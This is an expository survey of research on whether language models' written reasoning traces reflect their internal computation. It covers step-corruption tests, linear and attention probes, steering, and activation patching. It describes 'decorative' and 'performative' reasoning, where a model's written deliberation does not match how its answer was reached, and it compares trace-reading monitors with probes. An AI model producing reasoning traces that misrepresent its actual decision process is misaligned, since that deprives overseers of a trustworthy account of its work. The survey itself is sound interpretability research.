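A step can contribute to an answer even if the model gives the same answer without it. Suppose a trace calculates the hypotenuse as 13 and later adds, "Check: 5, 12, 13 is a known right triangle." If a researcher corrupts either one, the model can still get 13 from the other, so testing one step at a time can make both look useless.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice. They first alter the step and leave everything before it intact, which shows whether the step is necessary. They then alter the numbers in all the earlier steps and test the step again, which shows whether it can lead the model to the answer without their support. Let y be the model's answer after its full trace, s the step, C the steps before it, and s′ and C′ the altered versions. The true-thinking score is

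TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ).

In the triangle example, when the steps before the check are correct, the probability of the answer 30 might be 0.98 with the check intact and 0.97 with it altered. When those earlier steps are altered, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.05. The check's score would then be ½(0.01 + 0.55) = 0.28, almost all of it from the second comparison.

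Zhao and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and change its numbers by at most 3, or delete the sentence if it has none. They then add the words "The final result is" and measure the probability of the answer y. They call steps with a score of 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, decorative steps made up almost 60 per cent of the traces of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and almost 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were sentences where the model appeared to check its work.

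Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron3-Super's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces. They report a 66 per cent reduction in length on MATH, but their table shows a fall from 732 to 488 tokens, or one third. Accuracy stayed at 88 per cent.

The score can miss a step's effect on later steps, because the model must answer immediately after the step under test. A sentence that sets up a method may leave that answer unchanged and still determine what the model writes next. In the triangle trace, "the hypotenuse is missing" would probably score close to zero for this reason. This may also partly explain why later steps tend to score higher. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate and say that it may miss some causal routes.

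They also averaged the hidden states for high-scoring steps and for low-scoring steps, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to a corrupted step that the model had been ignoring should make the model use the step and get the answer wrong. On one set of competition problems, this happened in 55 per cent of cases with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 4 per cent for a random direction of the same size. Subtracting the direction, so that the model would ignore a harmful step, had an effect less specific to that direction. It corrected 55.7 per cent of the answers, but the random direction corrected 26.9 per cent. With a Nemotron model on harder problems, the figures were 91.2 and 76.5 per cent, so disturbing the step in almost any direction produced most of the effect.

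### Dependence and task difficulty

The tests by Ye and Zhao force the model to answer straight after the altered step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the model continue writing. They took 7,691 correct answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, each with at least three written steps, and corrupted a step at one of three points in the trace. They deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. This gave 21,238 continuations that they could label. In each, the model either ignored the error and answered correctly, pointed out the error and recovered, or followed it to a wrong answer.

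They then repeated the experiment on two other models. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the task in brackets (all in per cent).

| Task | Gemma-2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9 (86.5) | 12.4 (55.3) | 5.1 (38.5) |
| MMLU | 22.3 (74.8) | 62.8 (40.8) | 2.7 (52.4) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9 (57.9) | 65.5 (40.1) | 16.8 (20.2) |

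Jia and Mu conclude that a model depends more on its trace when the task is harder for it. Their comparison across datasets is weak evidence for this, because they used wrong numbers on GSM8K and wrong statements on the other two, so they added the missing combinations. Wrong statements on GSM8K misled Gemma in only 6.5 per cent of cases. Wrong numbers misled it in 64.5 per cent on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, 16 times the rate for wrong numbers on GSM8K. Within MMLU, where the format and the types of error were the same, the rate rose from 7.5 per cent on high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent on global facts.

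In a regression, difficulty accounted for 98.8 per cent of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8 per cent. But the type of error made a large difference on the multistep arithmetic problems, where wrong statements misled Gemma in 18.6 per cent of cases, far fewer than wrong numbers did. Accuracy is also not a sufficient measure of difficulty. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard have similar accuracy, but their error rates are 12.4 and 40.9 per cent. School maths questions state all the numbers needed, which may make a wrong step easy to replace.

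The global facts result also doesn't fit the idea that hard tasks need written steps because they take more sequential steps than one forward pass allows. Recalling a fact takes few sequential steps. A model that can't reliably recall a fact may follow a confidently worded false statement in its own trace. The test therefore measures both how easily inserted text can change the model's answer and how much the model relies on steps it wrote itself.

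Two people independently labelled 500 of the continuations and agreed every time on whether an error had led to a wrong answer. Their labels matched the study's in 96.2 per cent of cases. The distinction between ignoring an error and correcting it was much less stable. Among continuations in which the error did not lead to a wrong answer, the automatic judge counted between 4.0 and 89.2 per cent as ignoring it, depending on the judge's instructions. The human labels also showed that the study had overcounted errors on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, the rate was 24 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, 15 per cent on MMLU and 0 on GSM8K, so the trend holds but is less steep.

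Jia and Mu trained probes to predict from Gemma's hidden states what the model would do with the inserted error. The best probe for whether the model would be misled was right 86.2 per cent of the time. A probe for all three outcomes was right 75.3 per cent of the time, only 8.1 points better than always guessing the most common outcome. That probe had reached 99.9 per cent with earlier labels based on keywords, but those labels partly reflected which type of error the researchers had inserted, and the probe had learned to detect that.

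In 11,556 generations, adding a probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote had no more effect than adding a random direction. A combination of eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where the model had been misled. Zhao and colleagues had more success, but they used different models and altered the states of the step itself, so both results could be correct.

The two ways of altering steps can give very different results for the same model. On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues found that a corrupted step reduced Gemma-2-9B's lead for the correct answer by 61.5 per cent on average, while Jia and Mu found that corrupted steps almost never led the model to a wrong answer. A smaller lead can still be enough for the right answer, and a model that continues writing can redo the calculation from the question. Jia and Mu also found that early errors did more damage than late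 ones (33.5 per cent, against 22.5 per cent), whereas later steps scored higher on average in Zhao's test. When the model must answer at once, the numbers closest to the result matter most, but when it continues writing, an early error can affect more of what follows.

### Unused or unmentioned, redundant or idle

A hint test can detect an unmentioned cause only when the cause changes the answer. If the note under the triangle question gives the correct total, "Sam got 30", a model that copies Sam's number can write the same trace as one that ignores the note, just as with a correct planted sum. The test also can't show whether the hint had any effect in the roughly two thirds of Young's runs where the model didn't switch to the hinted option. Some of those hints may have done nothing, while others may have made the wrong option more likely, but not enough for the model to choose it.

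Altering the written steps leaves a similar gap. If the model still answers 30 after the written 13 is changed to 14, it may never use the written number, or it may normally use it but fall back on a hidden calculation from 5 and 12 when the number looks wrong. Zhao's second comparison removes the support of the earlier written steps, but the question has to stay in the prompt, so the model can still calculate the hypotenuse from it. Even if the model doesn't use the written 13, that number may accurately record a 13 it calculated internally. These possibilities differ in which hidden states contributed to the answer in the original run, and edits to the text don't reveal that.

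## What probes measure and what they find while a model reasons

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states before the model writes it down, or when the model never writes it at all. In the triangle problem, a researcher might suspect that the model has already worked out the hypotenuse when it writes "the hypotenuse is missing". If her probe can read the length from the hidden states at the word "missing", the length was available three steps before it appeared in the trace. She still wouldn't know where it came from or whether the model used it.

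### Building a probe

It is easiest to start with a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the hypotenuse is longer than 20 cm. The researcher would:

1. write several thousand triangle problems and label each one "longer" or "not longer";
2. run the model on them and save the hidden state at one token and one layer, say the word "missing" at layer 20;
3. fit a linear classifier to most of the saved states;
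4. test it on the rest.

The classifier computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. With only three, a state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1, 0.5, −2) and a constant of 0.3 would give 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, which σ turns into a probability of 0.69 that the hypotenuse is longer than 20 cm. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. By repeating the procedure at other layers and tokens, the researcher can map where the information is available.

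The test needs more care when each trace supplies many hidden states. States from the same trace resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them may classify the others by identifying which problem they came from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) avoids this by splitting its data by question, so that no probe is tested on a trace it was trained on. Like many such studies, it reports AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, and a probe can't improve its AUROC by always guessing the more common label.

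Some probes are simpler than this. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) averages the hidden states for questions that the model ends up answering "yes", does the same for "no", and uses the difference between the two averages as its probe. It takes the states at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the trace begins. Whether "yes" is option A or option B varies at random, so the probe has to detect the answer rather than the letter. More complex probes include multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks that can combine the numbers in a hidden state in more complicated ways. An attention probe takes a weighted average of the states at many tokens and learns which tokens to weight most.

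### What a high score leaves open

A complex probe may do the computation that the researcher attributes to the model. For example, an MLP probe given only the lengths of a right triangle's two legs could learn to calculate the hypotenuse itself. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for simple probes on these grounds in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, citing Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 review of probing.

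Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Their probes had to name the part of speech of each word in a text from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. If "dog" drew tag 15, then 15 was the right answer wherever "dog" appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, both here in per cent:

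| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task. But the large MLP can memorise nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is much weaker evidence that the hidden states represent parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

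Later papers criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that pure memorisation is the best strategy for it, unlike the real task, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored 74.5 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A high control score may partly reflect how clearly the hidden states identify words, because each random tag depends only on the word's identity. The control assumes, however, that hidden states can't contain the random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest message that would convey the labels to someone who has the hidden states. The message is longer if the probe must be complex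 or needs a lot of data to get the labels right.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about memorisation, but high selectivity doesn't show that the model computed the property. In the triangle example, longer legs make a longer hypotenuse, so a linear probe that added the two leg lengths would usually be right about the 20 cm threshold and would be highly selective, even if the model had never calculated the hypotenuse.

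To test whether a probe relies on surface cues, researchers can compare it with a baseline classifier that receives only those cues. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a model will answer a factual question correctly. If the test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training data ends, a probe can succeed by detecting that the question mentions 2025. The study therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events and trains a baseline classifier on only the question's year, subject, length and keywords. Only the probe's margin over that classifier counts as evidence about the model's internal information.

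None of these checks can show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Hou and colleagues warn, citing earlier work that includes *Amnesic Probing* by Elazar and co-authors (2021), that a model may encode information by accident. Amnesic probing tests whether the model uses the information by removing it from the hidden states and checking whether the model's predictions change.

### Reasoning trees in attention weights

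In an early attempt to find multi-step reasoning inside a language model, Hou and colleagues read attention weights instead of hidden states. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to find the k-th smallest number in a list of 16. They thought the model might pick out the k smallest numbers and then choose the largest of those, which makes a small reasoning tree. Their method, MechanisticProbe, averages the attention from the last token across all heads in each layer. Two classifiers then compare each number's attention pattern with those of labelled examples, one to predict whether the number belongs to the tree and the other to predict its level in it.

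The researchers also ran the same probe on a model with random weights, and rescaled the results so that this baseline scored 0 and a perfect probe scored 100. A probe that scored 0.9 on the trained model and 0.6 on the random one would get 100 × (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 75. For k from 1 to 8, the probe on the fine-tuned GPT-2 scored between 77 and 94 for picking out the numbers and between 88 and 98 for identifying their level. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 couldn't do the task, and the probe scored at most 26 and 21. The probe could pick out the small numbers from the early layers, but it couldn't identify the k-th smallest well until layer 10 of 12. The numbers came in any order, so their position in the list is unlikely to explain the results.

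Results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA were more mixed. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems stated in English, the score for picking out the useful statements fell from 45 to 9 as the number of statements rose from 4 to 24, while the model's accuracy fell only from 95 to 86 per cent. On school science questions the score was 97, but the model answered 56 per cent of them correctly, so a model can evidently attend to the right facts without reaching the right answer. Across random samples of ProofWriter problems, the score for the tree's levels correlated with accuracy at 0.71, though harder problems in some samples may have lowered both.

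Hou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 used these attention patterns. Removing the 10 per cent of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular size greatly reduced accuracy, whereas removing 40 per cent of those that focused on particular positions made little difference. The size-sensitive heads therefore matter, but any method of finding the k-th smallest number has to compare sizes, so the result isn't evidence for the two-stage method over another.

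### How far the trace has got

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (first version 2025, revised 2026), trained linear probes to predict how much of a reasoning trace a model has completed. They collected traces for about 25,000 maths questions from each of three small reasoning models and divided every trace into ten equal parts. The probe predicted which tenth a token came from, using only the hidden state at that token. The best probe used a middle layer of Qwen3-4B and was right 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Its predictions were off by 1.1 tenths on average. Its accuracy fell to 21.2 per cent on traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which it had not trained on.

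Token position is a serious confound here. A probe that could detect a token's position and had learned the usual trace length would beat random guessing without detecting any progress towards a solution. It would also do badly on unusually long traces, because token 10,000 usually comes late in the training examples but may come early in a trace of 40,000 tokens. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that their result may partly reflect position and expected length. They compared the probes with chance, but used trace-length baselines in a later experiment, where they trained the models to write progress estimates into the trace.

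The label also depends partly on chance. If a model stops at token 12,000, then token 3,000 was 25 per cent of the way through. A different random continuation from token 3,000 might have stopped at 6,000, which would make the label 50 per cent. The hidden state at token 3,000 is the same in both cases, so no probe could predict both labels correctly. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same point and found that this ambiguity was smallest for Qwen3-4B, the largest of their models.

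### Whether the answer will be right

A model's hidden states can also predict whether an answer will be correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. Zhang and colleagues split each trace at such words into chunks with one answer each, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the answers. They trained a probe on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each chunk. When they searched over probe sizes, they often ended up with a purely linear probe.

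On three sets of maths problems and one of logic problems, the researchers report that probes scored above 0.7 AUROC when tested on the kind of problem they were trained on. The probe for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored over 0.9 on AIME, a hard maths competition. The probes transferred well between similar datasets but less well across subjects. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the competition problems in MATH scored 0.83 on the school problems in GSM8K and 0.63 on logic problems.

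The probe detected some of this signal in the same 8-billion-parameter model before the model wrote its answer. Its accuracy on MATH peaked at 79 per cent at the end of a chunk. It was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through and 10 points lower halfway through. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to make full use of this information.

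The probe might instead be detecting how hard the problem is. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of easy problems right and 30 per cent of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detects only difficulty, and predicts "right" for every easy problem and "wrong" for every hard one, will be correct 80 per cent of the time. Its AUROC will be 0.81, although it has no information about whether any particular attempt succeeded. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) does recover difficulty from hidden states with linear probes, after removing whatever the length of the trace could predict.

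*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports that few studies that predict outcomes from hidden states control for problem difficulty. In its own preregistered test, summary features of the model's internal dynamics did not detectably improve AUROC over a baseline that already included difficulty. The researchers then searched from 128 to 2,048 tokens into the trace and found no point where the features helped. They also closely reconstructed an earlier positive result, which disappeared when they compared only attempts at the same problem.

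*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the first 48 tokens of looped models' responses to predict whether their answers would be correct. A baseline using features of the question and token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.681, and hidden states alone had 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by only about 0.05. When the study compared pairs of responses to the same question, to hold difficulty fixed, a probe on the hidden states scored 0.740, while the baseline features picked the right response 52 per cent of the time.

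The two results don't necessarily conflict, since full hidden states contain much more information than a few summary features. But the second result is based on 73 pairs from 43 questions, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.636 to 0.831. The current evidence suggests that much of what correctness probes detect is information about the problem, and that they may also detect something about the particular attempt.

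A probe that predicts failure well may still not find the faulty step. Subhnil (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, notes that a wrong answer can mean that the problem is beyond the model, that another attempt would have worked, or that one bad step ruined a trace that could have succeeded. A probe trained on final answers gives all three the same label. When such a probe read an 8-billion-parameter model's traces at their midpoint, it missed 81 per cent of the cases where a single step had made the trace unrecoverable and 47 per cent of those where another attempt would have succeeded. A differently trained probe on the same hidden states did better on the single-step cases than on the others, so which failures are harder to detect depends on the probe's training as well as the model. No single probe located the faulty step more accurately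 than a rule that used only the trace's length.

### When the answer is settled

If a probe can read the model's final answer early in a trace, the rest of the trace may have had little effect on that answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained attention probes to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, using prefixes cut at random points to keep the probes from relying on the trace's length. Linear probes on a single token performed close to chance, probably because most tokens don't carry the answer.

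The study compared the probe with two other methods at each point in the trace. In forced answering, the model has to choose an option immediately. A monitor, another language model, reads the text so far and identifies which option, if any, the reasoning has reached. On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the beginning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together.

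Boppana and colleagues measured how much faster the probe's accuracy rose than the monitor's, with 0 meaning that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's traces lagged behind its hidden states on hard questions as well. They call a trace performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing without disclosing an answer that it already holds with high confidence.

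A model may still change an answer that a probe can read early. On a question about what a line of Python 3 prints, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 reached 90 per cent confidence in an option that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 of its trace, the model began discussing the difference between the versions, and its answer and the probe's prediction both changed to another option. If the model had stopped early, it would have answered incorrectly. Even when a model keeps its first answer, the later steps may have been a check that could have changed it.

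In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence started at 90 per cent or more and never fell below that. These responses averaged 0.020 moments of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that such moments reflect real uncertainty. But the moments were almost half as frequent in the confident responses as in the others, so a single "wait" is weak evidence that anything has changed inside the model. Attempts to match individual moments with jumps in the probe's confidence gave inconsistent results across models and datasets.

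In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) located more precisely the point where the answer settles. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raised this confidence the most. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, the gain at the boundary was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer tended to settle in one jump. The jump came 43 to 68 per cent of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the dataset, and 13 to 23 per cent of the way through Gemma's.

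They then randomly changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME problems. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of cases. When they kept the whole trace and changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95 per cent. When they changed half the numbers instead, the answer stayed the same in 27 per cent of cases for the cut trace and 72 per cent for the whole one.

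Scalena and colleagues conclude that the steps after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer, and call them epiphenomenal. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the altered later steps still followed correct earlier ones, while the altered earlier steps had nothing after them that might correct the error. Altering half the numbers in the later steps also changed more than a quarter of the answers, so those steps must have some influence. The experiment does show that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer. Scalena and colleagues note that the later text may have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with follow-up questions.

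Finding the boundary by cutting the trace takes a separate run for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to find it from hidden states. The labels came from the cutting experiment: no confident guess yet, a confident guess that later changes, or the final answer. A guess counted as confident if p was more than halfway between its values with no trace and with the full trace. If those were 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the threshold would be 0.55. On MATH-500, the probes gave these results (in per cent):

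| Model | Fired before the boundary | Fired exactly at it | Never fired | Median share of trace skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 27 | 0 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16 | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 0–2 | 48 |

The range for Qwen covers all four datasets. On MATH-500 alone, its probe always fired. The probes usually fired late, with a median delay of 9 per cent of the trace for gpt-oss-20b and 30 per cent for Gemma.

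Scalena and colleagues compared the probes with cutting every trace at the same fraction of its length, to check that the probes were not just learning where the boundary usually falls. This baseline is generous because it uses the trace's full length, which is unknown until the model stops writing. On MATH-500, fixed cuts reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 80 to as little as 57 per cent. Stopping when the probe fired kept 89 per cent of the original accuracy and saved 39 per cent of the tokens. A stricter rule, which waited for five consecutive signals, kept 98 per cent of the accuracy and saved 26 per cent of the tokens. The baselines did not include a classifier that reads only the text. The boundary may often be the sentence where the model writes down its result, which a reader could find without a probe.

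Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty had a strong effect. The way Scalena and colleagues selected traces may explain the difference. They discarded every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found their clearest cases of performative reasoning on questions of that kind.

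### From availability to explanation

A probe shows what information is available in the hidden states and when. A mechanistic explanation must also show where the information came from and whether the model uses it. If the triangle researcher can read 13 at the word "missing", the model may have calculated it from the legs or copied it from a note in the prompt, and the probe would give the same reading in both cases. She can distinguish them by tracing which components wrote the number there. She can test whether the model uses the number by changing it and checking whether the output changes.

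Interventions can also give probes better labels, based on what the model does with a hidden state rather than what a researcher thinks the state contains. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, once with step-by-step reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied hidden states from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last prompt position of the answer-only run. They called a state "recovering" if that run then gave the correct answer, which happened with 17 per cent of Llama's states and 28 per cent of Qwen's. Linear probes on the states predicted which were recovering, with average AUROC scores of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

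Earlier states in a trace recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes. For Llama, the real probe scored 0.836. A control trained with one random label for all states at the same position scored 0.615, which shows how much a probe can gain by recognising positions. A第二control trained on real labels shuffled among states at the same position scored 0.552. Because this shuffling moves labels between questions, the real probe may still have benefited from detecting which questions were easy. Its score on a task had no significant relation to the model's accuracy on that task, but that check doesn't test for differences in difficulty between questions within a task.

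The next step was to intervene at the same layer and position. A probe's weights are often a poor guide to which direction to push the hidden state. Suppose one number in the state is signal plus noise, and another is only the same noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But a change in the signal affects only the first number, so it moves the state in the direction (1, 0). Pushing along the weights would also change the second number, which doesn't depend on the signal.

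This problem is worse in real probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between each probe's weights and the direction along which recovering and failed states differ. The median was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, compared with 0.71 in the two-number example. This may be one reason Jia and Mu could not steer a model with probe directions, while Zhao and colleagues had some success doing so with a difference between averages.

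Mehrafarin and Konstas also built their directions from averages. For each question, they took the mean of its recovering states, subtracted half the mean of its failed states, and rotated the direct run's hidden state to point in the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent for Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent for Qwen, above the 69 and 77 per cent they reached with written reasoning. The responses averaged 19 tokens, compared with about 200 or more for the written traces.

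These figures don't mean that the models could reason this well on their own, because the researchers needed the correct answer to decide which states were recovering, so each direction may carry information about its own answer. Consistent with this, a direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement, and rotating towards the mean of the failed states cut accuracy to 9 and 16 per cent, well below the direct run. The experiment does show that changing one hidden state at this site, before the model writes anything, can determine the answer.

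Probes are most useful to mechanistic work for choosing which hidden states to test by intervention. A trace of 500 tokens in a 40-layer model has 20,000 hidden states, and each intervention takes a separate run. Mehrafarin and Konstas limited their patching to three late layers to save compute, and still had 1.77 million states per layer for Llama. A probe can score every state from one run, which leaves a short list to test. The list should also include some states where the probe does badly, because the model may store information there in a form that the probe can't read. A high score doesn't guarantee that a state affects the answer, either. Liang and Pan could read values from continuous thoughts that had no measurable effect on it.

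An intervention can also show that the probe detects something other than what its label suggests. Suppose the triangle researcher replaces the hidden state at "missing" with one from a triangle with sides of 8, 15 and 17 cm. If the answer changes from 30 to 34 (5 + 12 + 17), the model was using a hypotenuse stored at that site. If it changes to 40 (8 + 15 + 17), the new state carried over the whole other problem. If it stays at 30, the model may never have used the stored length, or may have recalculated it from the legs.

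## Evidence from replacing hidden states

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads from a hidden state through activation patching, which replaces that state with one from another run. The interpretation of the result depends on which two runs they compare, where they make the swap and what they measure afterwards.

### The patching procedure

To find where a model stores the hypotenuse in the triangle problem, the researcher could proceed as follows:

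1. Write two prompts that differ in one controlled way. One gives legs of 5 and 12 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm, and the other gives legs of 8 and 15 cm, so the perimeter is 40 cm.
2. Run the model on the first prompt, the source, and save its hidden states.
3. Choose a layer and a token, such as layer 20 at the word "missing".
4. Run the model on the second prompt, the target. At the chosen layer and token, replace the hidden state with the saved one, and let the later layers and tokens compute as usual.
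5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the source's answer.

For the last step she could count changed answers, but a difference in scores also picks up smaller effects. Let m be the model's score for "30" minus its score for "40". A common measure is

restored share = (m_patched − m_target) / (m_source − m_target).

If m is 6 in the source run, −4 in the target run and 1 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference between the two runs, since (1 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.5.

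The source and target can also be the same run. Pan and colleagues describe work by Biran and co-authors on questions that need two facts, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Early layers identify the linking fact (France), and later layers use it to find the answer. When a model fails, it has often identified the linking fact with too few layers left for the second step. In back-patching, researchers copy a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and run the remaining layers again. This corrected some of the failures, as one would expect if a shortage of layers had caused them.

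### Sufficient states and necessary states

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Denoising copies a state from a run that shows the behaviour of interest into one that doesn't. If the behaviour appears, the state was sufficient to produce it. Noising copies a state the other way, and if the behaviour disappears, the original state was necessary.

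A hidden state can be sufficient to produce an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose the note "Sam got 32" makes a model answer 32, and two attention heads each carry Sam's number forward. Copying either head's output into a run without the number may be enough to produce 32. But removing the number from only one head doesn't change the original answer, because the other head still supplies it.

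A state can also be necessary for an answer without being sufficient to produce it. Suppose the model stores the sum of a triangle's legs in one place and the hypotenuse in another, then adds them. It computes 17 + 13 = 30 for the first triangle and 23 + 17 = 40 for the second. Copying only the leg sum from the first run into the second gives 17 + 17 = 34, which is neither triangle's perimeter. Copying the leg sum from the second run into the first gives 23 + 13 = 36 instead of 30, so the correct answer does depend on that state.

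Whether a patched state is sufficient also depends on the target run. Both prompts include a request for a perimeter, so the patched state doesn't have to carry that request. If the target prompt had included a request for an area instead, the same state might have had no useful effect.

When there is no suitable second prompt, researchers sometimes replace a state with zeros. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that this necessarily puts the model outside its normal conditions. A real state copied from another prompt can cause the same problem. After the patch, the model may have a state for legs of 5 and 12 cm while the text still gives 8 and 15 cm, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces.

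Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching only one direction within a state can give a false positive. Suppose a state contains two numbers. The first differs between the runs, but later layers use only the second, which is normally 0. The source state is (1, 0) and the target state is (−1, 0). Patching only the direction (1, 1) produces (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes through a route that was inactive in both runs. Patching the whole state would have produced (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

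Chen, Plaat and van Stein summarise a reply by Wu and co-authors, who argue that such effects are a normal result of networks spreading information over many numbers, and that patching can still reveal real structure. This is a reason to keep using patching, but a single successful patch still needs further tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts, and control patches that use unrelated states. The evidence for a mechanism is strong if patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

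### Testing a proposed algorithm

A patch that changes the output shows that the patched state matters, but not what it represents. Causal abstraction tests a claim about what the state represents by comparing the result of each patch with the prediction of a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first calculates s = a + b, stores s in a particular hidden state, and then calculates s + c.

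The target problem is 3 + 4 + 5, so s = 7 and the answer is 12. The source problem is 6 + 2 + 9, so s = 8 and the answer is 17. If the proposal is right, copying the state from source to target should change s from 7 to 8 and give 8 + 5 = 13. An answer of 12 would mean the swap had no effect, and 17 would suggest it carried over the whole source problem. The researcher repeats this for many pairs and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the model gives the predicted answer.

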